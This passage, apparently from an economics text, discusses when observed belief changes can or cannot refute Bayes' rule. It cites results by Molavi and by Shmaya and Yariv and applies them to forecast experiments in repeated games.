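Molavi proves that when there are finitely many possibilities, Bayes' rule can explain people's later beliefs unless some people come to believe in a possibility their prior gave probability zero. So if the prior gave every possibility a positive probability, no pattern of later beliefs can refute Bayes' rule. With infinitely many possibilities, the condition is that the average later probability of any event be at most some fixed multiple of its prior probability.

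The stricter tests described earlier add assumptions about what people expected to hear. Comparing the average later belief with the prior assumes that people knew the true odds of each kind of evidence. They fail this test because the average is 0.8 and the prior is 0.5. Shmaya and Yariv's condition assumes only that people were right about which kinds of evidence could occur. They fail this test too, because the prior is below both later beliefs, 0.7 and 0.9. Either failure shows that people were not Bayesians with the assumed expectations, but they may still be Bayesians with others.

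Forecasts in a repeated game have the same problem, because any series of forecasts is consistent with some belief about a single opponent. The students in Nyarko and Schotter's experiment could have been Bayesians who believed that the probabilities of their opponents' moves changed wildly from round to round, except for any student who was certain of one move and then saw the other.

To test the updating rule itself, an experimenter has to learn what a player expects before the evidence arrives. One way is to ask about more than the opponent's next move. Suppose a player puts the chance that his opponent cooperates at 0.8 in the first round and, after seeing cooperation there, at 0.9 in the second. Before the game began, he should have put the chance of cooperation in both rounds at 0.72. Aoyagi and colleagues asked only about the next move, partly because harder questions would have left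 time for fewer games.
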